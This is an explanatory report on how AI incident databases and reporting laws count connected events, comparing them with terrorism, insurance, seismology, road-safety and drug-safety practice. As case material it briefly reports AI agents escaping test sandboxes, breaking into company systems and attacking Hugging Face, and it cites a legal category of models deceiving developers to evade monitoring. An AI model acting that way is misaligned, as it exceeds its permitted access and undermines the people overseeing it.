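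It is hard to estimate how many duplicates there are. The OECD's *Event Registry data* gives accuracy figures for the method the OECD used before November 2024. In a test on 339 examples, 89 per cent of the cases the older model flagged as incidents were real incidents, and it found 90 per cent of all the real ones. These figures measure how accurately the model judged whether a sentence describes an AI incident, so a model with perfect scores could still list one incident several times. The figures also no longer describe the current system, because the OECD has been reprocessing its older entries with the newer method.

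The monitor's growth rate is unclear. The OECD's methodology gives about 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, a difference of about 7,300 entries over a year.

### Anthropic's disclosure in the OECD monitor

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 is a good test of this method because Anthropic described three incidents at three organisations and later published a follow-up about the same three. At the start of September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training and some cyber-security tests in response, although there had been no new break-in.

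The monitor has at least two entries for Anthropic's case alone, and three more that combine it, or seem to combine it, with other developers' cases:

- The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated 30 July and covers all three organisations in one entry.
- An entry of 10 August on Irregular's test environments, which the OECD classified as one incident, covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.
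- The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), also of 10 August, adds the Chinese developer Moonshot and the attack on Hugging Face.
- The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) has the same date and concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.
- The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers the follow-up and again describes access to three organisations' systems.

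One episode therefore has several entries. The follow-up article became a new incident even though the language model that classified it identified a discussion of "mitigation efforts and organizational responses". The model classified the article as mainly about the break-ins, and the break-ins as having caused real harm. Both classifications may be correct, but neither shows that the break-ins were new. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the pause in testing would be a response to the existing incidents.

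The four-day window explains the September entry, which came about a month after the disclosure, but not the three entries of 10 August, which all have the same date. The software must have failed to match those three, or the model must have classified them as different events. Separating them has some basis, since one entry is about a testing company and another is about politicians' demands for testimony, but these are different news stories about largely the same incidents.

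The duplicates also have different labels. Both list harm to reputation, but the July entry also lists harm to human or fundamental rights, while the September entry also lists economic or property harm. Someone who searched the monitor for economic or property harm would find the September entry but not the July one, though both describe access to the same three organisations' systems.

### The same cases in both databases

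The OECD's monitor also has several entries about the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A week later, the OECD added *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), which describes another victim of the same agents. Three days after that, it added *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), which covers the same two companies and reports that OpenAI had widened its investigation. The AI Incident Database instead updates the existing record when there is a new victim or an investigation.

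The monitor made the opposite error with AISI's test. The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) merges AISI's findings with Meta's separate case, and its summary attributes both to AISI, using the institute's old name. A reader would conclude that AISI had caught a Meta model hacking into another company. The classifying model also labelled the entry an incident "despite no successful harm", although the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

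| Case | Total given by the organisation itself | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 1 | 1 incident, 4 reports | 1 entry, shared with Meta's case |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 1 | 1 incident, 12 reports | 3 entries, and at least 1 shared with other cases |
| Anthropic, July disclosure | 3 | 3 incidents, 16 reports each | 2 entries, and 1 to 3 shared with other cases |

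The AI Incident Database lists five incidents for these three cases, and the OECD's monitor has at least nine entries, some of which also cover events at Meta and Moonshot. The monitor splits one episode into several entries and merges several episodes into one. Even if these errors happened to produce the right total, a researcher could not use the entries to count each developer's incidents.

Anthropic's three incidents fit the editors' rules because each involved a different model, so none was a variant of another. But their report counts overlap, since Anthropic disclosed all three in one post and many articles must have covered them together. The 48 reports under the three incidents could be as few as 16 documents.

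The editors dated all three incidents to 30 July, the day of the disclosure, though the earliest break-in happened in April. Under their guide, they should use the date of the event, and the date of publication only as a last resort. A monthly chart based on their dates would show three break-ins in July and none in the spring.

The database's totals in the table match those of the organisations themselves. The editors and the organisations may both have drawn the boundaries well, or the editors may have followed the organisations' disclosures. Google's case suggests that the editors at least partly followed the disclosures. The AI Incident Database has one incident in which Google's Gemini reportedly gained access to three companies' protected systems during a cyber-security evaluation, but it has three incidents for Anthropic, whose models also entered three organisations.

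The difference may be justified, because Google's incident had only one report and editors prefer separate incidents when each victim is independently documented. Google's three break-ins may also have come from a single model in a single test. But if the number of incidents depends on how much detail is available, comparing the two companies by that number would make the more open one look worse, as with METR's catalogue.

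Adding the two databases' counts would be even worse, because nearly every case here appears in both. The prefix that McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2022 would show which database numbered a record, but someone would still have to establish that one incident in the first database and three entries in the second all describe the Hugging Face attack.

### Where careful editors still disagree

Human editors avoid most of these errors, but their decisions are not fully repeatable. Paeth and colleagues reviewed two schemes for classifying the database's incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, records what kind of harm occurred, and annotators had applied it to 214 incidents. Repeated revisions to its definitions, examples and instructions reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people's cultural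 and personal experience affects how they judge questions such as whether an intangible harm occurred.

Those differences concern the labelling of harm. Disagreement about incident boundaries could be larger or smaller, and would be fairly easy to measure. Several editors could independently sort the same batch of articles into incidents. If one editor counted 40 incidents and another counted 55, researchers would know that a difference of that size between two years might come from the editing alone.

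The other scheme, which classifies the technical causes of failures, makes disagreement easier to inspect. Its annotators save the passages they relied on, explain their reasoning and mark whether each cause is known or only possible, so another person can check the decision and change it. Atherton and McGregor ask for similar documentation when editors decide what belongs to one incident, but only if an editor departs from the usual rules, so an ordinary decision to merge two events may go unexplained.

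Some of the ambiguity comes from the sources. Paeth and colleagues found that reports on self-driving car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another, and that investigators group such crashes together. One incident in the database is a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The current guide normally treats a collision as an incident and an investigation as a response, so an editor applying it to the same material today might create a dozen or more incidents, if the sources described each crash separately.

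When harm is spread thinly over a large population, it can be unclear whether there was an event at all. In one of the database's cases, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more content about election fraud to the users who were already most sceptical of the result. No single recommendation clearly harmed anyone. Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database includes such cases as incidents. Atherton and McGregor are stricter, and normally classify a study that reports only a pattern, without identifiable events, as an issue rather than an incident.

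Changing the rules for what belongs to one incident does not automatically change earlier decisions. Atherton and McGregor want large clean-ups of past records to be planned projects with a defined scope and a record of the changes. Until someone carries one out, incidents from different years may follow different boundary rules, even though they are numbered in a single sequence.

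## What do incident-reporting laws count?

A company subject to a reporting law often has only days to decide where one incident ends and the next begins, while an editor at the AI Incident Database can wait for more evidence. How the company groups events can determine whether it has to report anything.

Most of these laws are new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California adopted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

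| Rules | Start | What triggers a report | First report due | Related events | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, but later for most high-risk duties | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | No rule | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 for the underlying duty | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Similar incidents may share a report | Not required |
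| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No rule | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety incident at a large developer | Within 72 hours | No rule | Yearly report |

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A faulty update causes an AI agent to wreck machinery at three factories on 1, 4 and 20 March. The factories belong to different companies, nobody is hurt, and the agent's developer learns of the damage at each factory on the day it happens.

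### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. But the EU has postponed the compliance deadlines for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. As a result, few companies may have to report before those dates.

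A provider must report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the member states where it occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the legal definition, which is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
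- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define the word "incident" on its own. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's official online text as amended to July 2026, has no rule on related events, and the draft guidance does not add one. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the legal deadline for the guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had apparently not published a final version by early October 2026.

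In the factory case, the provider could treat the faulty update as one malfunction that harmed three companies and file one report, or treat the agent's behaviour at each factory as an incident and file three. The draft's test of causation is consistent with both counts. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, which is true of both the update and the agent's behaviour at each factory.

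If the factories were in three member states, the provider would have to notify three authorities on either reading. Each authority would then have to notify the Commission immediately, so the Commission would receive three notifications even if everyone agreed that there had been one incident.

The rules for deployers, the organisations that use a system, could also produce duplicate reports. Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. If the provider answered none of the three factory owners, each would have to file a report, probably without knowing about the other two.

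The Commission's draft makes infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale." One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A single wrong match would not qualify, so the provider has to group errors before it can decide whether to report. The draft does not explain over what period or across which customers to group them.

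The Act's closest thing to a grouping rule is its definition of a "widespread infringement". One version covers harm to people's collective interests that has common features, occurs at the same time in at least three member states and involves the same operator. A provider must report a serious incident of this kind within two days, but the definition doesn't determine how many incidents to count. Damage to three companies' machines would probably not qualify, because the definition concerns the collective interests of individuals.

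Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes one harmful occurrence. Their example is the espionage campaign GTG-1002, in which the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked harmless. They argue that the campaign would not clearly be reportable, because the harm came from the accumulation of tasks.

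They are right that the draft has no general method for adding up small events. But its examples of fundamental-rights violations include repeated errors, and its causation test allows for indirect harm. The espionage campaign is also an awkward test case for Article 73, because the draft expressly leaves incidents with general-purpose models to other rules.

A total of Article 73 reports would also leave out incidents that are reported only under other EU laws. Where certain other laws already require equivalent reports, as they do for many banks and energy companies, the AI Act report covers only infringements of fundamental rights. In other sectors, such as toys and lifts, a provider may have to report the same incident under two laws. Adding up reports across laws would therefore fill the gap in the first group of sectors but count some incidents twice in the second.

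### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lets signatories include "multiple similar serious incidents" in the report of the first if they occur within the reporting timelines.

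The Code allows 15 days to report serious harm to property, so in the factory case the first report would be due by 16 March. It could include the damage of 4 March. Whether the damage at the third factory on 20 March needs a separate report depends on what "reporting timelines" means. If the phrase means only the first deadline, the third factory needs its own report. If it also includes the deadlines for later updates, due at least every four weeks, and for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, one series of reports could cover all three cases.

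Combining incidents into one report is optional, so another signatory could file three separate reports for the same events. A combined report also still treats them as separate incidents, so a regulator would get a total of one by counting reports and three by counting the incidents in them. Counting reports would therefore make the total too low here, whereas with news coverage it usually makes the total too high.

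The clause may also delay urgent reports. A signatory that combines incidents must meet the deadline for the first one. That incident could be property damage, and the second could be a serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid. The grid disruption would normally be reportable within two days, but on a literal reading the signatory could wait for the 15-day deadline that applies to the property damage. The AI Office could object that the incidents are not similar, but the Code's glossary defines a "similar model" and not a similar incident.

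These reports are better suited to recounting incidents than the OECD's form. Signatories must give start and end dates, the victims and the chain of events. They must later add a root cause analysis and any connected patterns they have found, such as near misses. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the Commission's matching template to 4 November 2025. However, the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, not incident reports or totals.

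It is less clear which incidents must be reported at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting, given that nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. It adds that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released.

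The opposing argument is that *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, part of the AI Act's introductory text, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and that the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

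The disagreement affects incident totals. One of Anthropic's first three incidents involved an internal research model. If the reporting duty covers only models on the market, that break-in might not be reportable, even though the same testing fault caused all three.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

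- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

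The factory case probably fits none of them, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. California's total would be zero whether the developer counted it as one incident or three.

When the damage is much larger, whether it counts as one incident or several can determine whether the developer has to report it. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". If each of the three factories lost $400 million and the agent's conduct met the law's other conditions, the developer would have to report if the losses counted as one $1.2 billion incident, but not if they counted as three separate incidents.

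SB 53 has no rule for choosing between them. A developer that did not want to report could point out that the factories had different owners and that the damage happened on different days. The Office could answer that one faulty update caused all of it. Both arguments are reasonable, and this ambiguity is a serious weakness because the threshold depends on the word "single".

From 2027, the Office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Readers can interpret a total in that summary only if the Office also explains how it counted connected events.

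New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but the Act's 72-hour reporting deadline gives a developer even less time to find out whether events are connected. A developer may have to report the same incident in both states, so adding the two states' totals would count it twice.

Both states' reporting triggers are narrow compared with the events of summer 2026. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. A database could list an attack by about 700 agents as one incident, and the attack could still add nothing to a state's count of legally reportable incidents.

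### Recurring incidents under DORA

The EU already has a grouping rule for financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to report major IT incidents. The details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772*.

An incident is major if it affects critical services and either somebody gained malicious, unauthorised access that may result in data losses or the incident crossed at least two of six thresholds. The thresholds cover clients and transactions, reputation, duration and downtime, geographical spread, data losses, and cost.

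Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if all of these are true:

- they occurred at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- they collectively meet the criteria for a major incident

Firms must check for such incidents every month, although microenterprises and some other firms are exempt. The Commission's reason is that repeated small incidents can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

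Suppose a bank has one million clients who use its payment service. An AI agent that manages the servers shuts the service down twice because of the same configuration error. Neither outage leads to media coverage, complaints or data loss, and neither affects another country.

| Measure | 12 March | 20 July | Combined | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | 60,000 (6%) | 55,000 (5.5%) | 115,000 (11.5%) | More than 10% or more than 100,000 |
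| Cost | €60,000 | €55,000 | €115,000 | More than €100,000 |
| Downtime | 50 minutes | 45 minutes | 95 minutes | More than 2 hours |

Neither outage crosses any threshold alone, but together they cross the thresholds for clients and cost, so the bank has to report one major incident. If the second outage had happened in October, outside the six-month window, the bank would not have had to report either.

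The combined figure for clients assumes that each outage affected different clients. If 20,000 clients experienced both outages, only 95,000 were affected in total, or 9.5 per cent. The bank would then cross only the cost threshold and would not have to report the outages. The regulation does not specify whether to count such clients once or twice, or whether to add the downtime of separate outages, so two banks with identical records could reach different answers.

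Grouping usually lowers a total, but in this example it raises the number of reportable incidents from zero to one, which makes the rule useful for supervision. The rule doesn't settle where an incident ends in general, because it applies only to incidents that are not major individually. If both outages had been large enough to report, the bank would have had two major incidents with the same cause.

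The rule also applies to each firm separately. If an agent broke into three banks through one fault, each bank would normally have to report its own major incident, provided the access counted as malicious. It might be hard to decide whether the access was malicious if the agent had mistaken a real bank for a test target.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), made under NIS2, the EU's cyber-security directive, applies a similar rule to cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital business. It uses the same six-month window and root-cause test, but the incidents must together meet the criterion for financial loss. The number of clients in the bank example would not count towards that criterion.

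### Why a duty and a statistic can use different groups

A reporting duty with a threshold needs a rule against avoiding it by splitting incidents into smaller ones. Without DORA's rule, the bank could have an outage every month, keep each one just below the thresholds and never report any of them. Testing the outages together removes much of the advantage of splitting, at least within a six-month period. But a chart of major incidents would then mix single large outages with groups of small ones, so a statistician would want to separate the two.

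A duplicate report is also likely to do less harm than a missing one. If three factory owners each report damage from the same update, an official may spend a few hours working out that the reports are connected. If all three assume that somebody else has reported it, the faulty update may stay in use. A reporting law should therefore tolerate some duplicates, even though a yearly total of incidents should not include them.

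Companies also can't wait to report until they know how all the events are connected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI revealed, on 21 July 2026, that its models were behind it. If both companies had faced a two-day deadline, two reports of the one incident would have been the right result at first, because waiting for a correct count would have left the authorities uninformed for several days.

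Article 73 allows for this kind of uncertainty by letting a provider submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that doesn't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report within two days and settle the question afterwards. The same approach would work for grouping. A provider could report the damage at the first factory immediately and add later that the same update had affected two others.

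The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) lists three stages of reporting under DORA, which are an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. The separate rules for the reporting template, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, allow a firm to send information for a later stage early if it already has it. A bank that recognises a recurring fault at once can therefore explain it before the final report.

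None of the four sets of AI rules has a procedure for joining reports from different companies. An authority could give each first notice its own number, then add a shared incident number once it had established that the notices concerned the same incident. It could then count incidents without duplicates and still see how many notices arrived and when each company reported. Deleting the extra notices would produce the same total but remove the evidence of whether each company met its deadline.

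Merging reports later also depends on records that may not survive. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident, so the Commission expects providers to track that information beforehand. Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the factory case, if the developer replaced the faulty update at all three sites without keeping a copy, it might become impossible to prove that the sites had shared a fault.

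## How do other fields count connected events?

People in other fields also have to count connected events, and some have done so for decades. Terrorism researchers, seismologists and insurers have to decide how to count several real events that share a cause. Road-safety and drug-safety agencies more often receive several reports of one event and have to avoid counting it twice. AI incidents raise both problems, as the linked runs at AISI and the duplicate entries in the OECD's monitor show.

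### Terrorism: separate attacks with links between them

The Global Terrorism Database has more than 200,000 records of attacks since 1970. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains it. Under the rule in START's *Codebook* (2021), events at the same place and time are one incident, but if either the time or the place is discontinuous, they are separate incidents. START gives four examples:

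- Four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city are four incidents.
- A bombing, and an armed attack the next day on police working at the scene, are two incidents.
- Militants who shoot five guards at a refinery's checkpoint and then blow up the refinery cause one incident.
- Hijackers who divert a plane and shoot two police officers at the airport cause one incident, because the hijacking is still in progress.

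A common plan makes no difference under this rule. START's *9/11, Ten Years Later* (2011) therefore describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as four coordinated incidents, although 19 men carried them out as one operation. START lists only three earlier successful attacks by al-Qaeda, on the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 and on the warship USS Cole in 2000, so the four incidents raised the group's total from three to seven. If each operation counted once, the embassy bombings would be one attack and the hijackings another, and the total would rise only from two to three.

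A researcher can get either count from the same records. One field in the database marks an attack as part of a "multiple" incident, and another lists the ID numbers of the attacks it was coordinated with. Unlike the related-incident links in the AI Incident Database, these links have only one meaning, so a researcher can merge linked records without reading each description.

Merging coordinated attacks into single events would change the total for the United States as a whole only slightly. START found that 13.7 per cent of US attacks were part of a coordinated attack. Merging these would reduce the total by about 7 per cent if they all came in pairs, or by about 10 per cent if they all came in fours. The reduction can be far larger with AI agents, since about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

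The rule has several known weaknesses. The two fields for coordinated attacks are systematically available only for incidents after 1997, so researchers can't reliably regroup older ones. If the sources don't give a time lag or exact locations for a complex event, START records one incident, so a well-reported series of attacks may produce a higher total than a poorly reported one. The rule also sets no minimum time gap between separate incidents. START counts the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers separately, although the planes hit about 16 minutes apart on one site. It treats the attack in the refinery example as continuous, although the militants would also need some minutes to get from the checkpoint to the explosives.

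Splitting an operation also means splitting its casualties. When news reports give only a combined figure for several attacks, START's staff divide it among the records. They used to divide it equally, which sometimes gave an attack a fraction of a death. Since 2017 they have assigned whole numbers by judgement. The total stays correct, but the number of deaths in each attack may be an estimate. If an editor split one AI campaign into several incidents and had only a combined figure for the losses, the losses for each incident might also be estimates.

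Other compilers use the opposite rule. *Selected terrorist attacks and related incidents worldwide*, from Johnston's Archive, counts coordinated attacks on a single day as one incident, so Johnston's *9/11 attacks, United States* has one record for all four planes. This rule takes account of the common plan, but the count can depend on whether attacks fall before or after midnight. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, so the rule doesn't settle how many incidents to count.

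### Insurance: one occurrence or two

Property insurers count "occurrences" because the number changes what they pay. Suppose a policy has a $1 million deductible, which the insured pays first, and a $100 million limit, both per occurrence. If two connected accidents cost $3 million each, the insured receives $5 million if they count as one occurrence and $4 million if they count as two. If the accidents cost $80 million each, the insured receives $100 million for one occurrence and $158 million for two. The insured therefore prefers to count small losses as one occurrence and large losses as separate ones, and the insurer prefers the reverse.

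Silverstein Properties leased the World Trade Center a few weeks before the 11 September attacks and had obtained about $3.5 billion of insurance cover per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. The destruction cost far more than that, so Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the two plane strikes counted as one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

Only one insurer had issued a final policy. The others had issued temporary contracts that did not define "occurrence", so the courts had to work out which definition each insurer had accepted. Silverstein's broker had sent many of them a draft policy known as the WilProp form. It counted as one occurrence all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes", regardless of the period or area over which they happened. In the 2003 appeal judgment, *World Trade Center Properties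 v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist), the judges held that two crashes under a single plan were at the very least a series of similar causes, and therefore one occurrence under the WilProp form.

Another insurer, Travelers, had offered its own form, which did not define "occurrence." Silverstein argued that under New York law an occurrence is the direct physical cause of a loss, so two planes made two occurrences. Silverstein cited a 1959 case in which two walls in adjacent buildings had collapsed 50 minutes apart during the same heavy rain. The insurer in that case argued that this was one accident because the rain had caused all the damage. The court counted two, partly because the first flood would not have caused the second without another defective wall. In 2003 the judges replied that New York law gave the word no uniform meaning, and they left a jury to decide how many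 occurrences there were under the Travelers form.

| Insurers | Wording | Who decided | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford, St. Paul and a division of Royal | WilProp form | Judges, without a trial | 1 |
| Nine companies and 20 Lloyd's syndicates | WilProp form | First jury, which found that they had accepted it | 1 |
| Nine other companies, including Travelers | Other wording, or none | Second jury | 2 |

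The second jury's verdict doubled what the last group of insurers might have to pay, from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, and put the most Silverstein could recover at $4.65 billion (Bagli, New York Times, 2004). An appeal court upheld both verdicts in 2006, leaving about $4.6 billion recoverable (Claims Journal, 2006). The same two crashes therefore counted legally as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others.

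Defining an occurrence did not always settle the count. Allianz, the insurer that had issued a final policy, had defined an occurrence to include a series of losses "arising out of one event", but the jury still found two occurrences for Allianz. Such a definition leaves open what counts as one event, much as the OECD's "series of events" does for AI incidents.

The broker's definition was broad so that Silverstein would pay fewer deductibles (Walker, 2006, in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*), but after a loss above the limit it favoured the insurers. Hardly anyone seems to have thought about this before the attacks. The broker sent Travelers a list of more than 76 differences between their two forms, and the definition of "occurrence" was not on it, according to the judgment on OpenJurist. By December 2004 the legal dispute had cost Silverstein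 an estimated $125 million. Companies and regulators would find it easier to agree on a grouping rule for AI incidents before a large loss, when nobody yet knows which count would suit them.

The WilProp wording would be a very broad rule for counting AI incidents. The break-ins during Irregular's tests might all count as one occurrence, because they had similar causes and the wording applies regardless of time and place. The approach in the two-walls case would probably count them separately, even if one faulty setting caused them all, because each break-in had its own model and target.

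Insurers use a simpler rule for storms. Robert Hartwig, an economist at an insurance trade group, told Bagli that four hurricanes in Florida in 2004 counted as four occurrences because more than 72 hours separated each from the next. If they had all hit within 72 hours, they would probably have counted as one. The rule is easy to check, but it can give arbitrary results. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an episode that ended on 5 July 2026, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began on 8 July. The gap was between 48 and 96 hours, so whether these counted as one occurrence or two could depend on the time of day when the first ended and the second began.

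### Seismology: removing aftershocks

Seismologists also use time windows, but after a larger earthquake the window is longer and covers a wider area. They use these windows because aftershocks can hide the long-term rate at which new earthquake sequences begin. Many estimates of seismic risk assume that these sequences begin independently of one another, as a Poisson process. The full earthquake catalogue violates that assumption, since a large earthquake can set off hundreds of smaller ones.

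The best-known method for separating aftershocks from other earthquakes comes from Gardner and Knopoff (1974), in *Is the Sequence of Earthquakes in Southern California, with Aftershocks Removed, Poissonian?*. They gave each magnitude a window in distance and time and treated smaller earthquakes inside it as aftershocks. The window is 40 kilometres and 155 days for magnitude 5, and 70 kilometres and 915 days for magnitude 7. According to a summary that accompanies an online copy of the paper, the method removed around 60 to 70 per cent of the earthquakes across four catalogues for 1932 to 1971. The remaining earthquakes, the mainshocks, fitted a Poisson distribution.

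Later researchers have found signs that Californian mainshocks still cluster after the aftershocks are removed. In 1985, Paul Reasenberg published an alternative method that links earthquakes into chains and usually removes fewer of them. Other methods estimate the probability that each earthquake is an aftershock instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Each method leaves a different catalogue, and seismologists can't confirm which is right because they have no independent record of which earthquake triggered which.

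Analysts who use the same windows can still reach different totals. Suppose a magnitude 5 earthquake, which has a window of 155 days, is followed in the same place by a magnitude 4 on day 130 and a magnitude 3 on day 160. The magnitude 3 falls outside the first earthquake's window but within the second's, which lasts 42 days. An analyst who gives windows only to mainshocks would keep it as a separate event, while one who also gives them to aftershocks would remove it. Agents can produce similar chains, for example if one run leaves a password, a second uses it to open an account, and a third finds the account but not the password.

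Removing aftershocks is reasonable for estimating how often new sequences begin, but it can badly understate harm. In September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Darfield, New Zealand, and caused no direct deaths. An aftershock of about magnitude 6.2 followed 171 days later and about 40 kilometres away, much closer to the centre of Christchurch, and killed 185 people. Gardner and Knopoff's windows were made for California, but applying them here would remove the deadly aftershock from the count and keep only the first earthquake.

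Declustering produces a second catalogue for a particular purpose, and seismologists keep the full one. An analyst of AI incidents could likewise count one event per cluster to estimate how often new trouble starts, and count every event to measure harm. The windows would be hard to copy, because seismologists can set them by magnitude, which instruments measure, and no comparable scale exists for agent incidents. An agent that leaks one password, for example, may do little direct harm but make many later actions possible.

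### Road safety: several reports of one crash

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before. One crash can produce several reports because the vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may both have to report it, and each may send updates. For the most serious crashes, the original order required a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day.

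NHTSA publishes the reports with fields that identify duplicates. Updates to a report keep its report number but have a new version number. Reports from different companies about the same crash share a "Same Incident ID". Researchers can therefore count each crash once and still see every report. The AI reporting laws don't provide for a shared number like this.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why the extra versions are worth keeping. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. This was one crash with two vehicles and several harmful steps. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Anyone who removed duplicates by keeping only the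 first report would have lost the dragging, the most important fact about the taxi's behaviour.

The matching can fail when reports give different times or places for a crash, or when a company withholds details as confidential. Changes to the reporting rule are a more serious problem for trends. In June 2025, NHTSA's third amendment extended the first deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and removed the duty to report some less serious ones. The amendment alone could therefore cause a fall in the number of reports after that date. Counting crashes instead of reports doesn't remove this effect, because some crashes no longer reach the data.

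### Drug safety: matching without names

Drug-safety agencies have a harder time spotting duplicates because they often don't know who the patient was. If a patient has a bad reaction to a drug, a doctor and the manufacturer may both report it to the national regulator. If the doctor also publishes the case in a journal, several companies that sell the drug may each find the article and report it again. The reports that national centres send to the World Health Organization's global database usually don't include names, so nobody can find duplicates just by searching for the same patient.

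The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the database, uses probabilistic matching. Its software scores each pair of reports by comparing them field by field, including drugs, reactions, age, sex, country and date of onset. Agreement raises the score and disagreement lowers it. Agreement on something rare counts for more, since two unrelated reports are much less likely to share a rare drug than a common one. The software flags pairs that score above a threshold as suspected duplicates.

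Several weak matches can together make a convincing case that two reports describe the same patient. Suppose two unrelated reports have a 1 in 2 chance of agreeing on sex, 1 in 80 on age, 1 in 500 on the drug and 1 in 200 on the reaction. If the fields are independent, the chance that they agree on all four is 1 in 16 million. But if 200 girls of the same age receive a vaccine at one school and several faint, their reports will match on all four fields, as well as on date and country, even though they describe different patients.

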